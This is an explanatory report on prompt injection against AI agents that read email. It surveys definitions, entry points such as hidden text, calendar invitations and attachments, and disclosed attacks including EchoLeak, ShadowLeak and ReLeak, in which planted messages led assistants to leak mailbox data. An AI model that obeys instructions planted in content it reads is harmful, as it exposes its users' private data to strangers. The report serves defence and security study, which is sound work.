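# Prompt injection against AI agents that read email: documented attacks and growing exposure

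## How an email can give instructions to an AI agent

Researchers have documented working attacks on released products in which an email makes the AI agent reading it follow the sender's instructions. Security firms have found similar attempts in real mail, but there are few proven victims.

An email agent is an AI system that reads a person's or an organisation's mailbox and may also draft, send, forward, file or delete mail. Some email agents are built into a mail program. Others are general AI assistants that reach the mailbox through a connector, a link that lets the assistant use an outside account. Each uses a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to it, so an email agent routinely processes messages from strangers, some of which may contain instructions written for the agent. Prompt injection is text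 that makes an LLM follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them.

### From the mailbox to the model

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes three components that handle a request such as "summarise my new mail". The language model interprets text and picks the next step, but it cannot access the mailbox directly. The email service stores the messages and carries out operations on them. The middleware, a layer of ordinary software between the two, assembles the text that the model receives and turns the model's output into calls to the email service.

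A simple request takes two rounds. First, the middleware combines the system prompt (the developer's standing description of the agent's role and limits), the user's request and a list of tools the model may call, such as one for searching mail and one for sending it, and submits this text to the model. The model responds with a call to the search tool. The middleware runs the search under the user's permissions, adds the contents of the new messages to the text and submits it all to the model again. The model then normally outputs a summary, but it can also output another tool call.

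Wu and colleagues write the material in front of the model at step *t* as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

where P_sys is the system prompt, I_u the user's instruction, M_t the mail retrieved so far and Ω the set of available tools. From this combined context the model selects either a mailbox operation or a safe reply in text. Before the search M_t is empty, and the developer or the user has supplied everything in the context. After the search M_t holds whatever strangers have sent. The attacker in this account controls nothing else: not the password, the mail server, the system prompt or the user's request. But the model's choice depends on all four terms together, and nothing reserves the power to command to the first two.

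Developers can label retrieved mail as content, but the labels are themselves only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's entry so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far and has no built-in category of "data" or "instruction". Training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside content and screening for suspicious text can all make a successful attack less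 likely. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not make one, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Not every injected instruction works. An order to send private mail to a stranger fits neither the agent's described role nor a request for a summary, and safety training makes models more likely to refuse it. In trials by Wu and colleagues, generic injections had an attack success rate (the share of test attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted) below 9%, although a method designed for email did far better. But this resistance only makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and a sender can try again. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a model does not do exactly the same thing every time and that an attacker can phrase an instruction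 in endless ways.

### Direct and indirect injection

The most widely used definitions of prompt injection come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a direct prompt injection occurs when a user's own input alters the model's behaviour in unintended or unexpected ways. An indirect prompt injection occurs when content from an external source, such as a website or a file, has the same effect. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, paraphrases the 2026 edition as saying that indirect injection arrives in content the user neither wrote nor saw.

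A malicious email to an agent is therefore indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not type anything into the agent or need an account on it. OWASP notes that people need not be able to see the injected text, as long as the model processes it. Text that software reads but a person looking at the message does not see is called hidden text.

OWASP's definitions of prompt injection include accidents. In one of its examples, a job applicant uses a model to improve a CV, unaware that the employer has put an instruction in the job description to expose AI-written applications. The narrower sense, in which the instruction comes from an outsider with no authority over the agent, is more useful for email.

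The security industry's use of "direct" and "indirect" injection can differ from OWASP's. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" when it tries to make an agent take an action, and "indirect" when it tries to fool a security system into passing a malicious message as harmless. A security system that uses a model to judge mail is an AI mail filter, not an email agent. Under OWASP's definitions, both attacks are indirect because both arrive in content from outside.

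Differing definitions of indirect prompt injection can reverse the meaning of a finding. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, written for Sublime in June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported that indirect attacks made up almost all the prompt injection the firm was seeing from real attackers. They meant that attackers were mostly targeting filters, but a reader using OWASP's definition would conclude that the main targets were agents.

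Jon Cefalu reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and Riley Goodside made it public that September, according to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022). Willison coined the name, after SQL injection. In 2023, "Not what you've signed up for", by Greshake and colleagues, described indirect injection, in which the instructions reach real applications through outside content. OWASP at first treated direct injection as another name for jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules, but its definition had widened by 2025, according to SC Media. OWASP still classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison considers it a separate problem, and insists on the distinction because developers who confuse the two tend to think that prompt injection only embarrasses the model's maker, and ignore the danger to their own users.

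### How the attack differs from phishing

Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre's description of ordinary phishing as mass emails that ask for sensitive information or link to fake websites built to capture login details. In business email compromise, a more targeted fraud, the sender poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or data. Both require someone to believe the message and then click, type a password or approve a transfer. Staff training and a telephone call to the supplier can help by keeping that person from believing the message.

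Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that injected instructions manipulate "machine reasoning rather than human behavior". The user may never open the message, since asking the agent to summarize the inbox can be enough to make the model read it. In a zero-click attack, the victim doesn't have to click anything or open a message, but may have to use the agent normally. Even a careful user has no suspicious link to avoid and can't see the instruction if its text is hidden. The best-known zero-click case is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

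A single email can contain both phishing and prompt injection. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human users and AI assistants. Sublime's statement that prompt injection does not target users is therefore true of the injected text, but the email containing it may also target users.

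### What the agent is allowed to do

Once an instruction has worked, the damage depends on the agent's permissions. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can hope to trigger only operations the agent can perform, such as searching, sending or deleting. Five levels of access matter, and a product may combine them in any way.

| Access | What it allows | What an injected instruction could cause |
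|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching, opening and summarising messages | A false summary, or private text placed in the agent's answer |
| Draft | Writing messages for the user to check | A misleading reply that the user sends without noticing |
| Send or forward | Sending mail without a separate check | Private mail sent to the attacker, or fraud from the user's own address |
| Use other tools | Reaching files, calendars, web pages or other accounts | Theft or changes outside the mailbox |
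| Remember | Keeping information between sessions | An instruction that still has effect after the session has ended |

Permission to read is often enough for an agent to leak data, because the way it displays its answer can send data out. OWASP gives the example of a model that summarises a web page containing hidden instructions, which make it insert an image whose address leads to an outside server. This leaks the user's private conversation, even though the user never gave the model permission to send anything.

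Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that an injection written to an agent's persistent memory affects every later interaction that draws on that memory. Deleting the original email would not remove the copy in memory.

Products also tend to have more permissions than the task needs. Respan's account of the 2026 OWASP list includes an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. David C advises developers to assume, as a worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An outsider has no right to send mail from the user's account, so a model reading an outsider's email should not have it either. The rule is sound, but following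 it means giving up much of the appeal of an email agent, which is that it can read a message from outside and then act on it.

### Three conditions for data theft

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. In June 2025 Willison stated three conditions that together make it possible and named them the "lethal trifecta":

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker may control;
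- it has an outbound channel, which is any route by which it can send data out, such as a message, a loaded image or a web request.

A mailbox holds private information, such as contracts, medical letters and password resets, and accepts text from anybody. An agent that can also send email could be tricked into leaking that information without using any other tool. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them.

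The outbound channel is usually the only condition that a designer can remove from an email agent without defeating the product's purpose. Willison found that vendors mostly fix reported flaws by closing this channel, which leaves the model as open to injected instructions as before. Users lose that protection when they connect more tools themselves, because a tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link can open a new channel. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the training company HackerDNA, reports that OWASP's 2026 edition cites the conditions as a check to make before deployment.

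They describe only data theft. Even if an agent cannot send data out, an attacker can make it give its user a false summary or, if it has permission, delete mail. Those attacks require untrusted content and an agent that someone relies on.

### Four grades of evidence

Reports about prompt injection often run together findings that prove quite different things. Four grades are worth keeping apart.

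A laboratory result comes from an agent or mailbox that researchers built or simulated for a test. It shows that a model can follow an injected instruction, and it lets researchers compare attacks and defences carefully. Wu and colleagues object that simulated environments simplify how mail systems behave and so miss weaknesses that appear only in live ones. A simulation can also overstate the risk, since a commercial product may have protections that the simulation lacks.

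A product demonstration is a successful attack by researchers on software that people use. EchoLeak is one example, as is most of the work by Wu and colleagues, who hijacked all 63 email-agent applications they tested. They notified 67 vendors, 22 of which formally acknowledged the risk, and the work led to 16 entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. Such results prove that a criminal could have done the same at the time of the test, but not that one did, and the vendor may since have fixed the flaw.

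An attempt in real mail is a message from a real attacker, such as those Barracuda found or those in an invoice fraud campaign that Sublime described in October 2026. It proves the attacker's intent, but not that any agent received the message, processed the injected text and obeyed it. The injected text may have been meant for an AI mail filter instead.

A case counts as harm to an identified victim only if a particular person or organisation lost data, money or control of an account, and there is evidence that an injected instruction caused the loss. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), published by Darktrace in May, put the number of documented victims of prompt injection at no more than a handful. Darktrace sells email security, so it has little reason to understate that number.

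OWASP's 2026 ranking shows the same gap on a larger scale. The project collected 7,714 incidents involving language models and could classify 6,639 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but that it would have fallen out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean attacks reach the public record. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean the defences are working.

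The low number of recorded incidents does not show that defences are working, because few attempts would also produce few incidents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* is closer to the second explanation, arguing that criminals have had little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people is still profitable. If defences are keeping the number down, harm should stay rare for as long as they keep up. If criminals simply have not needed the method, it could become common as soon as email agents are a more rewarding target than their owners. Under either explanation, the record would omit thefts that nobody noticed.

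## Where in a mailbox the instructions can be placed

Depending on the product, an email agent may read older messages quoted below a reply, attached files, calendar entries and web pages as well as new messages, and a stranger can put text in any of these. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers of hidden instructions, and attack tools now generate emails, PDFs and invitations to carry them. The main entry points differ in what a person can see and in what the user has to do before the agent reads the planted text.

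| Entry point | What the person sees | What the agent reads | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible message text | The instruction, if they read the message | The same text | Ask for a summary, or use another feature that covers the message |
| Hidden text | An ordinary message | The message and the instruction | The same, though some summaries run unasked |
| Quoted thread | Older messages, usually far down or collapsed | The whole thread | Ask about the conversation |
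| Attachment or shared file | The document as displayed | All the text software can extract from it | Ask the agent to process the file |
| Calendar invitation | An event among others, sometimes out of view | Titles and descriptions of events | Ask about the schedule |
| Linked web page | A link, or nothing | The text of the page | Use an agent that can open pages, and sometimes approve the visit |

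### Message text, visible and hidden

Instructions can work even when they are in the visible text of an email. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Heinzelmann and Port, describes tests by the security firm ERNW on Shortwave, an email program that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. After several more elaborate attempts failed, the testers wrote a visible request for any AI summarising the email to include a harmless word, and the summary included it. A visible postscript in another message made the assistant list the functions it could call. Anyone reading these emails would have noticed the requests, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading the emails themselves.

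ERNW then hid its instructions with formatting, since the sender of a formatted email controls how each part of it appears. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, reported the same weakness in Google's assistant. When the recipient clicked the button to summarise an email, Gemini followed a hidden instruction and added a false security warning that appeared to come from Google. The click may not be necessary, since TechSpot reported that summaries in the Gmail mobile app run automatically.

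Microsoft's Copilot also analyses the entire message body, according to TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*. Researchers from the security firm Permiso tried summarising an email with a button in Outlook, the chat pane beside it, and Copilot in Teams. Each behaved slightly differently, so a safe result in one interface is weak evidence that the others are safe.

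Forcepoint, another security firm, advises developers to pass the model only the text the user can see. It gave this advice after an August 2026 test in which hidden text took over an email summariser the firm had deliberately built without protections. Following the advice would keep the agent from reading hidden text, but ERNW's visible requests would still get through. Hiding text can also make an attack easier to detect, because a filter can treat concealment as suspicious. Microsoft has seen a spike in invisible characters in real mail.

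### Quoted threads and attachments

A reply often contains the whole earlier conversation, which an agent reads to understand the latest message. Robylon, a company that sells AI agents, points out that forwarded chains include text from people who were never the recipient's customers. It adds that agents also read signatures and automatic footers, which people rarely check.

A sender can also fake the earlier messages in a thread. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that Sublime observed in October 2026, in which the messages included fabricated reply chains. Scholten and Filar found a phishing email with an unrelated, stolen customer-support thread below a large blank space. In both cases the thread was meant to make the message look legitimate, so the evidence for this entry point is weaker than for the others.

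Attachments, like formatted emails, can contain text that the reader doesn't see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex two versions of an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. Both versions showed five questions and an optional challenge, but one PDF also contained a hidden sixth problem. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. The experiment dates from November 2026, so it bears on current systems. However, the user supplied the file directly, and the hidden request was harmless. An assistant that will do extra algebra may still refuse to send out private mail.

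An attacker can also put instructions in a shared file instead of an email attachment. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Zenity demonstrated this in 2025 against ChatGPT's connector to Google Drive. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to share a document containing hidden instructions with them. When the victim asked ChatGPT to process the document, it carried out the instructions with no further action from the victim.

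### Calendar invitations

A calendar can display a meeting before the recipient has agreed to attend. This lets colleagues see a proposed time alongside their other commitments while they decide, but it also lets strangers add entries to the calendar. Tenable's *No, You Aren't Being Invited to Win a New Car* describes how spammers used this feature and stresses that it is intended behavior, not a vulnerability.

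Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, add them only if the sender is known, or wait until the user responds to the invitation email, according to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*. A known sender is someone in the user's contacts, in the same organisation, or with whom the user has dealt before. Google introduced the known-sender option to prevent spam, in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022).

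Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, studied what such an invitation could do once Google's assistant, Gemini, read it. They put instructions in the title of an event, or in the subject line of an email, and sent it to their own account. The attack began when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was next on the calendar. Gemini then fetched the event titles, which brought the planted text into the conversation. In several demonstrations, the harmful action came one step later, when the user thanked the assistant.

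The instructions could affect more than the calendar, because Gemini could also control other services and apps. It deleted an event, switched on a boiler, opened windows in an apartment and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. In another test it sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website. The paper describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on mobile phones and Google Assistant. The disinformation scenario relies on an earlier researcher's work, and the self-spreading worm is extrapolated from the theft of email subject lines, so not all 14 are new demonstrations.

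The researchers call these "1/2-click" attacks because the user has to ask about meetings or mail but does so every day. Under this report's definition, they are zero-click attacks. The user might not see the event. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* explains that the list displayed only five events until the user asked for more, while Gemini processed all of them.

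Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop its defences. In a statement that June, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with videos of them working on released products.

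In January 2026, after the fixes, the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack that placed instructions in the description field of a calendar invitation (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 2026). When users asked about their schedule, Gemini could be made to summarise private meetings and copy the summary into a new event, according to Android Authority (2026). Google has since added protections against this attack too. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for Google that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

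Strangers now have a harder time getting invitations onto the calendar itself. In March 2026, Grossi announced in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* that Brown University was changing its default from "everyone" to known senders because unwanted invitations were getting past its anti-phishing systems. By September, Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* described a similar restriction as Google Calendar's default. The stricter setting does not stop a malicious colleague, spouse or former friend, all of whom Nassi et al. consider plausible attackers. It also leaves the invitation email in the inbox, where an agent that reads mail can still find it.

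### Pages linked from a message

An agent that can open web pages may also read instructions that were never in the email. In ERNW's tests, an email made Shortwave's assistant save an instruction in its memory to start each conversation by fetching a web page the researchers controlled. They could then change the instructions by editing the page, without sending another email.

This worked only if the user had turned on browsing, which was off by default, and either approved each visit or had turned the approval box off. Heinzelmann and Port thought both conditions likely, but did not measure how many users met them. After their report, Shortwave began showing users exactly what the assistant saves to memory and restricted browsing to paying customers. ERNW did not retest the browsing feature.

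An attacker can also target a mailbox through a web page, without sending an email. Willison (2025) discusses an example from the browser company Brave in which a browser agent was summarising a web page that contained instructions to open the user's Gmail and read the title of a recent message. The agent began to follow these instructions.

### The agent has to retrieve the message

A planted message can sit in a mailbox for months, and it has no effect until it is part of the mail given to the model (M_t in Wu and colleagues' notation). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that the attacker depends on the agent coming across the text during a legitimate task.

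An agent that reads all new mail meets this condition automatically. *LivePI* (2026), a test of AI agents, has the user ask the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, so a newly arrived attack email is certain to be among them. Shortwave's one-click functions for organising the inbox and finding urgent messages worked in nearly the same way. They gathered messages in bulk and passed their contents to the model, so ERNW's email only had to be somewhere in the inbox. To get there, it had to pass Gmail's spam filter, because Shortwave also treats as spam whatever Google classes as spam.

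An agent that searches the mailbox to answer a question is a harder target, because it picks out a few messages that seem relevant and the attacker's message has to compete with all the legitimate ones. But the attacker can wait for a search that retrieves it. *EchoLeak* (2025) concerns an attack on Copilot that began with a single email, and CanIPhish's *How Attackers Are Targeting AI Assistants And Copilots* notes that the attack could take effect when Copilot later retrieved that email for an unrelated request. Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, writes that the attacker wants the email to be delivered, look ordinary and stay in the inbox.

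### How often a search finds planted text

In January 2026 Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured this step, which they say most earlier tests had skipped by assuming that the model already had the malicious text in front of it. They studied search based on embeddings. An embedding model E turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question q with each stored message m by cosine similarity:

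sim(E(q), E(m)) = E(q) · E(m) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(m)‖)

It then gives the language model the K highest-scoring messages. In the main tests K was 5, so a planted message had to score among the top five.

The first part of the study used 11 public text collections on subjects such as medicine and finance, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each collection, the researchers took 100 questions and planted one malicious text per question. A plain instruction was never retrieved from any collection, which is unsurprising because an order addressed to an AI has little in common with a question about, say, travel expenses.

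Adding a string of five to ten tokens, optimised to raise the text's score for a particular question, made retrieval nearly perfect in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, retrieval typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was harder when many legitimate documents closely matched the question.

All eight embedding models in the study were vulnerable, although the researchers compared them on only one collection, of financial questions. Preparing a string cost as little as $0.21 per question. But the attacker needs a good idea of which embedding model the target uses, because a string made for one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. Rephrasing the question mattered less, lowering retrieval by under 10% in most collections.

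The second part tested whole agents on real email, taken from the published archive of the energy company Enron. The researchers chose one user with more than 50 sent and received messages, had an AI model write ten questions based on that user's mail, and planted one malicious email for each question. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. One set-up used a single agent, and the other divided the work among several. The optimised emails reached the model almost every time, but what happened next varied enormously. These are the attack success rates for the strongest version of the attack:

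| Set-up and attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent: send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Single agent: run a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| Several agents: run a program that steals login keys | 80% | 36% |

The study's headline figure of 80% therefore applies only to GPT-4o in the multi-agent set-up. Chang and colleagues suggest that the attack worked there because the agent running the program received it from another agent it trusted and never saw the original email. A single GPT-4o agent retrieved the malicious email just as reliably but almost always declined to run the program, so retrieval is necessary for an attack but far from sufficient.

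This test used real messages and plausible questions, so it is more realistic than one that hands the agent a malicious email. It is still a laboratory result from one person's mail and ten questions. The researchers built each attack around a question they already knew, whereas a real attacker would have to predict what the user will ask. They also gave the agents a tool for running programs, which someone who only wants help with email has little reason to enable. They tested only embedding search, but many systems combine it with keyword search or re-rank the results before the model sees them, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either step might weaken the attack. None of this protects an agent that reads every new message, because the attacker's email doesn't have to turn up in a search.

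## How an agent has been made to leak a mailbox

After an agent has read a planted message, two more things must happen before anyone loses data. The agent has to collect something private, and that data has to leave. Researchers have made several released products do both, in the same sequence each time:

1. The attacker sends a message to the victim's mailbox.
2. The user makes a normal request, such as asking for a summary of recent mail or an answer to a question about work.
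3. The agent retrieves the message and reads the instructions along with legitimate material.
4. The agent gathers private data, using the permissions the user has given it.
5. The data leaves through an outbound channel and reaches a server that the attacker controls.

The fourth step looks like ordinary work, because searching the user's mail and files is the agent's job. The fifth does not require sending mail, because a request for an image can carry the stolen text in its web address. A company can monitor such a request if it comes from an employee's browser, but not if it comes from an AI vendor's servers.

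Four disclosures between June 2025 and December 2026 fit this sequence. The last, ReLeak, covers three separate attacks. Security firms found all the flaws, and none reported a real victim.

| Attack | Product | Finder | Outbound channel | Fixed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Image in Copilot's answer | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT's Deep Research agent | Radware | Web request from OpenAI's servers | August 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
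| Superhuman | Superhuman's email assistant | PromptArmor | Image in the assistant's answer | Before disclosure | January 2026 |
| ReLeak (code) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Program run by Copilot | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak (files) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Link in a file Copilot created | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak (image) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Image fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

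### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into workplace programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how it functioned, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025 they found that a single email could make Copilot leak data, and told Microsoft. The flaw is listed in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. The case study *EchoLeak* describes the theft as remote and unauthenticated, meaning the attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation.

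*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the account by the researchers who found the flaw. Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mail, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then passing the relevant results to the model. EchoLeak could leak any of these results, as well as the earlier conversation and details such as the user's name. How much one attack could take depended on what Copilot had retrieved for that conversation, which was less than the whole mailbox, although the researchers' email directed Copilot to the most sensitive material.

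In Aim's first version of the attack, Copilot showed the victim a link that contained the data, and the victim had to click it for the data to leak. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. One image version worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The final version required only normal use of Copilot. It also kept Copilot from naming the malicious email as a source, so the victim would have had trouble tracing the leak.

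According to Ravia, Copilot retrieves the researchers' email when the user asks about a related topic. The researchers wrote the email to match many common workplace topics, so they did not have to predict a particular question. Goldman, whose account is less detailed, writes that Copilot "scans the user's emails in the background", which makes it sound as though the attack could run without the user doing anything.

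Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, while Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The two assessments are compatible. Earlier attacks also hid private data in web addresses, but according to Ravia, they either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could take only a narrow range of data.

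Aim named the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the organisation is untrusted, so it should not influence what the model does with information from inside. In EchoLeak the email had that influence because the model had access to both. The principle resembles the rule about dropping privileges that David C relays. Ravia argues that a specific name helps people build specific defences, just as programmers developed a targeted protection for one type of memory error after distinguishing it from others.

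Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman this was very slow for a problem of this kind. Microsoft first had to involve the right teams and explain a new type of attack to them. It tried a fix in April 2025, then found related problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May as well. Aim waited until the fix was complete before publishing.

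Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, while Aim said only that it was not aware of any affected customers. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records, though it did not explain how it had checked.

### ShadowLeak and Superhuman

In September 2025 the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks on its own and could connect to Gmail. In Radware's demonstration, the user asked the agent to go through recent mail, and one message contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent an employee's name and address, taken from another email, to a server outside the company.

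EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to load an image, whereas in ShadowLeak the agent made the web request itself, from OpenAI's cloud. Nothing had to appear on the user's screen, and the stolen data never crossed the employer's network, so the employer's security equipment had nothing to detect. Radware demonstrated the attack on Gmail and expected the same approach to work on other accounts that users could connect to Deep Research.

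Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, about two weeks before Radware published. The disclosure describes a test and gives no evidence that a criminal had used the method.

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in AI assistant. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed, in another demonstration on a real product, that one malicious email could make the assistant leak messages the user had received from other people. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant sent out the contents of dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, by putting them in the address of an image. Of the four disclosures, this one comes closest to the theft of a mailbox, since ShadowLeak's published example took only a few personal details. Superhuman treated the report as an urgent incident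 and issued a fix before PromptArmor made the attack public.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new zero-click attacks against Copilot. Each began with an email the victim never had to open (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). When the victim later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Copilot could draw on any confidential information the victim had permission to see (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

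The first used an image, as EchoLeak had. Copilot put confidential data into the image's address, the user's browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the data to an outside server. This flaw is CVE-2026-124115.

The second, CVE-2026-124132, used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the user's cloud storage. The researchers made Copilot put a link containing confidential data in such a file. Microsoft's systems later processed the file in the background and followed the link. In Cato's tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document, so closing the chat would not have stopped the leak.

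The third flaw, CVE-2026-78501, involved Copilot's ability to run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got a program to send data directly to an outside server. Antipov reports a severity score of 8.6 for this flaw, raised from an initial 7.4, and could not confirm public scores for the other two. Customers can give the same tool for running programs to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

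Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the program-running flaw in about four to seven weeks and the other two in roughly 12 to 16 weeks. At least one of the attacks therefore remained possible until 15 November, less than three weeks before disclosure.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* likewise reports no known thefts. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes the claim that there were no victims to Microsoft, but the body attributes it to Cato. Cato's assurance is weaker than the one for EchoLeak, because Cato can't inspect Microsoft's records of how customers used Copilot.

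### When the way in is a link or web page

In February 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published an audit of Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant made by Perplexity. The auditors put instructions on web pages and asked the assistant to summarise those pages. The user was logged in to Gmail in the same browser, so the assistant could open the mailbox. The auditors used four techniques to get it to send them private information from the mailbox.

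Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. The audit therefore shows that an attacker can use a web page to steal mail through a browser agent, but not that the released browser had the same weaknesses.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that searches a company's information. Varonis's *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists the data within reach as emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click a link containing the attacker's instructions, and data then left through Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* adds that the victim did not have to type anything.

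Requiring the user to click gives little protection when the link looks genuine. The link in this attack led to a real microsoft.com address, so staff who had learned to check where a link goes would have found nothing wrong. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that phishing protection and web filters might also have difficulty detecting it.

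The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft lowered its score because the attack needed the user's involvement, while the database's score was based on the assumption that it did not. The published attack required a click, which fits Microsoft's assumption.

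Neither score measures actual theft. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), which reproduces details from the flaw's public record, gives Microsoft's status for it as "Not Exploited". Okemwa's headline, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026), suggests a crime, but the "attackers" were Varonis's researchers.

Blocking malicious messages before they reach the mailbox, as Microsoft tries to do, could prevent EchoLeak or ReLeak. But it can't protect a mailbox from instructions on a web page, or from a link like the one in SearchLeak if the link reaches the victim through a chat message or a website.

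### Why Copilot failed again

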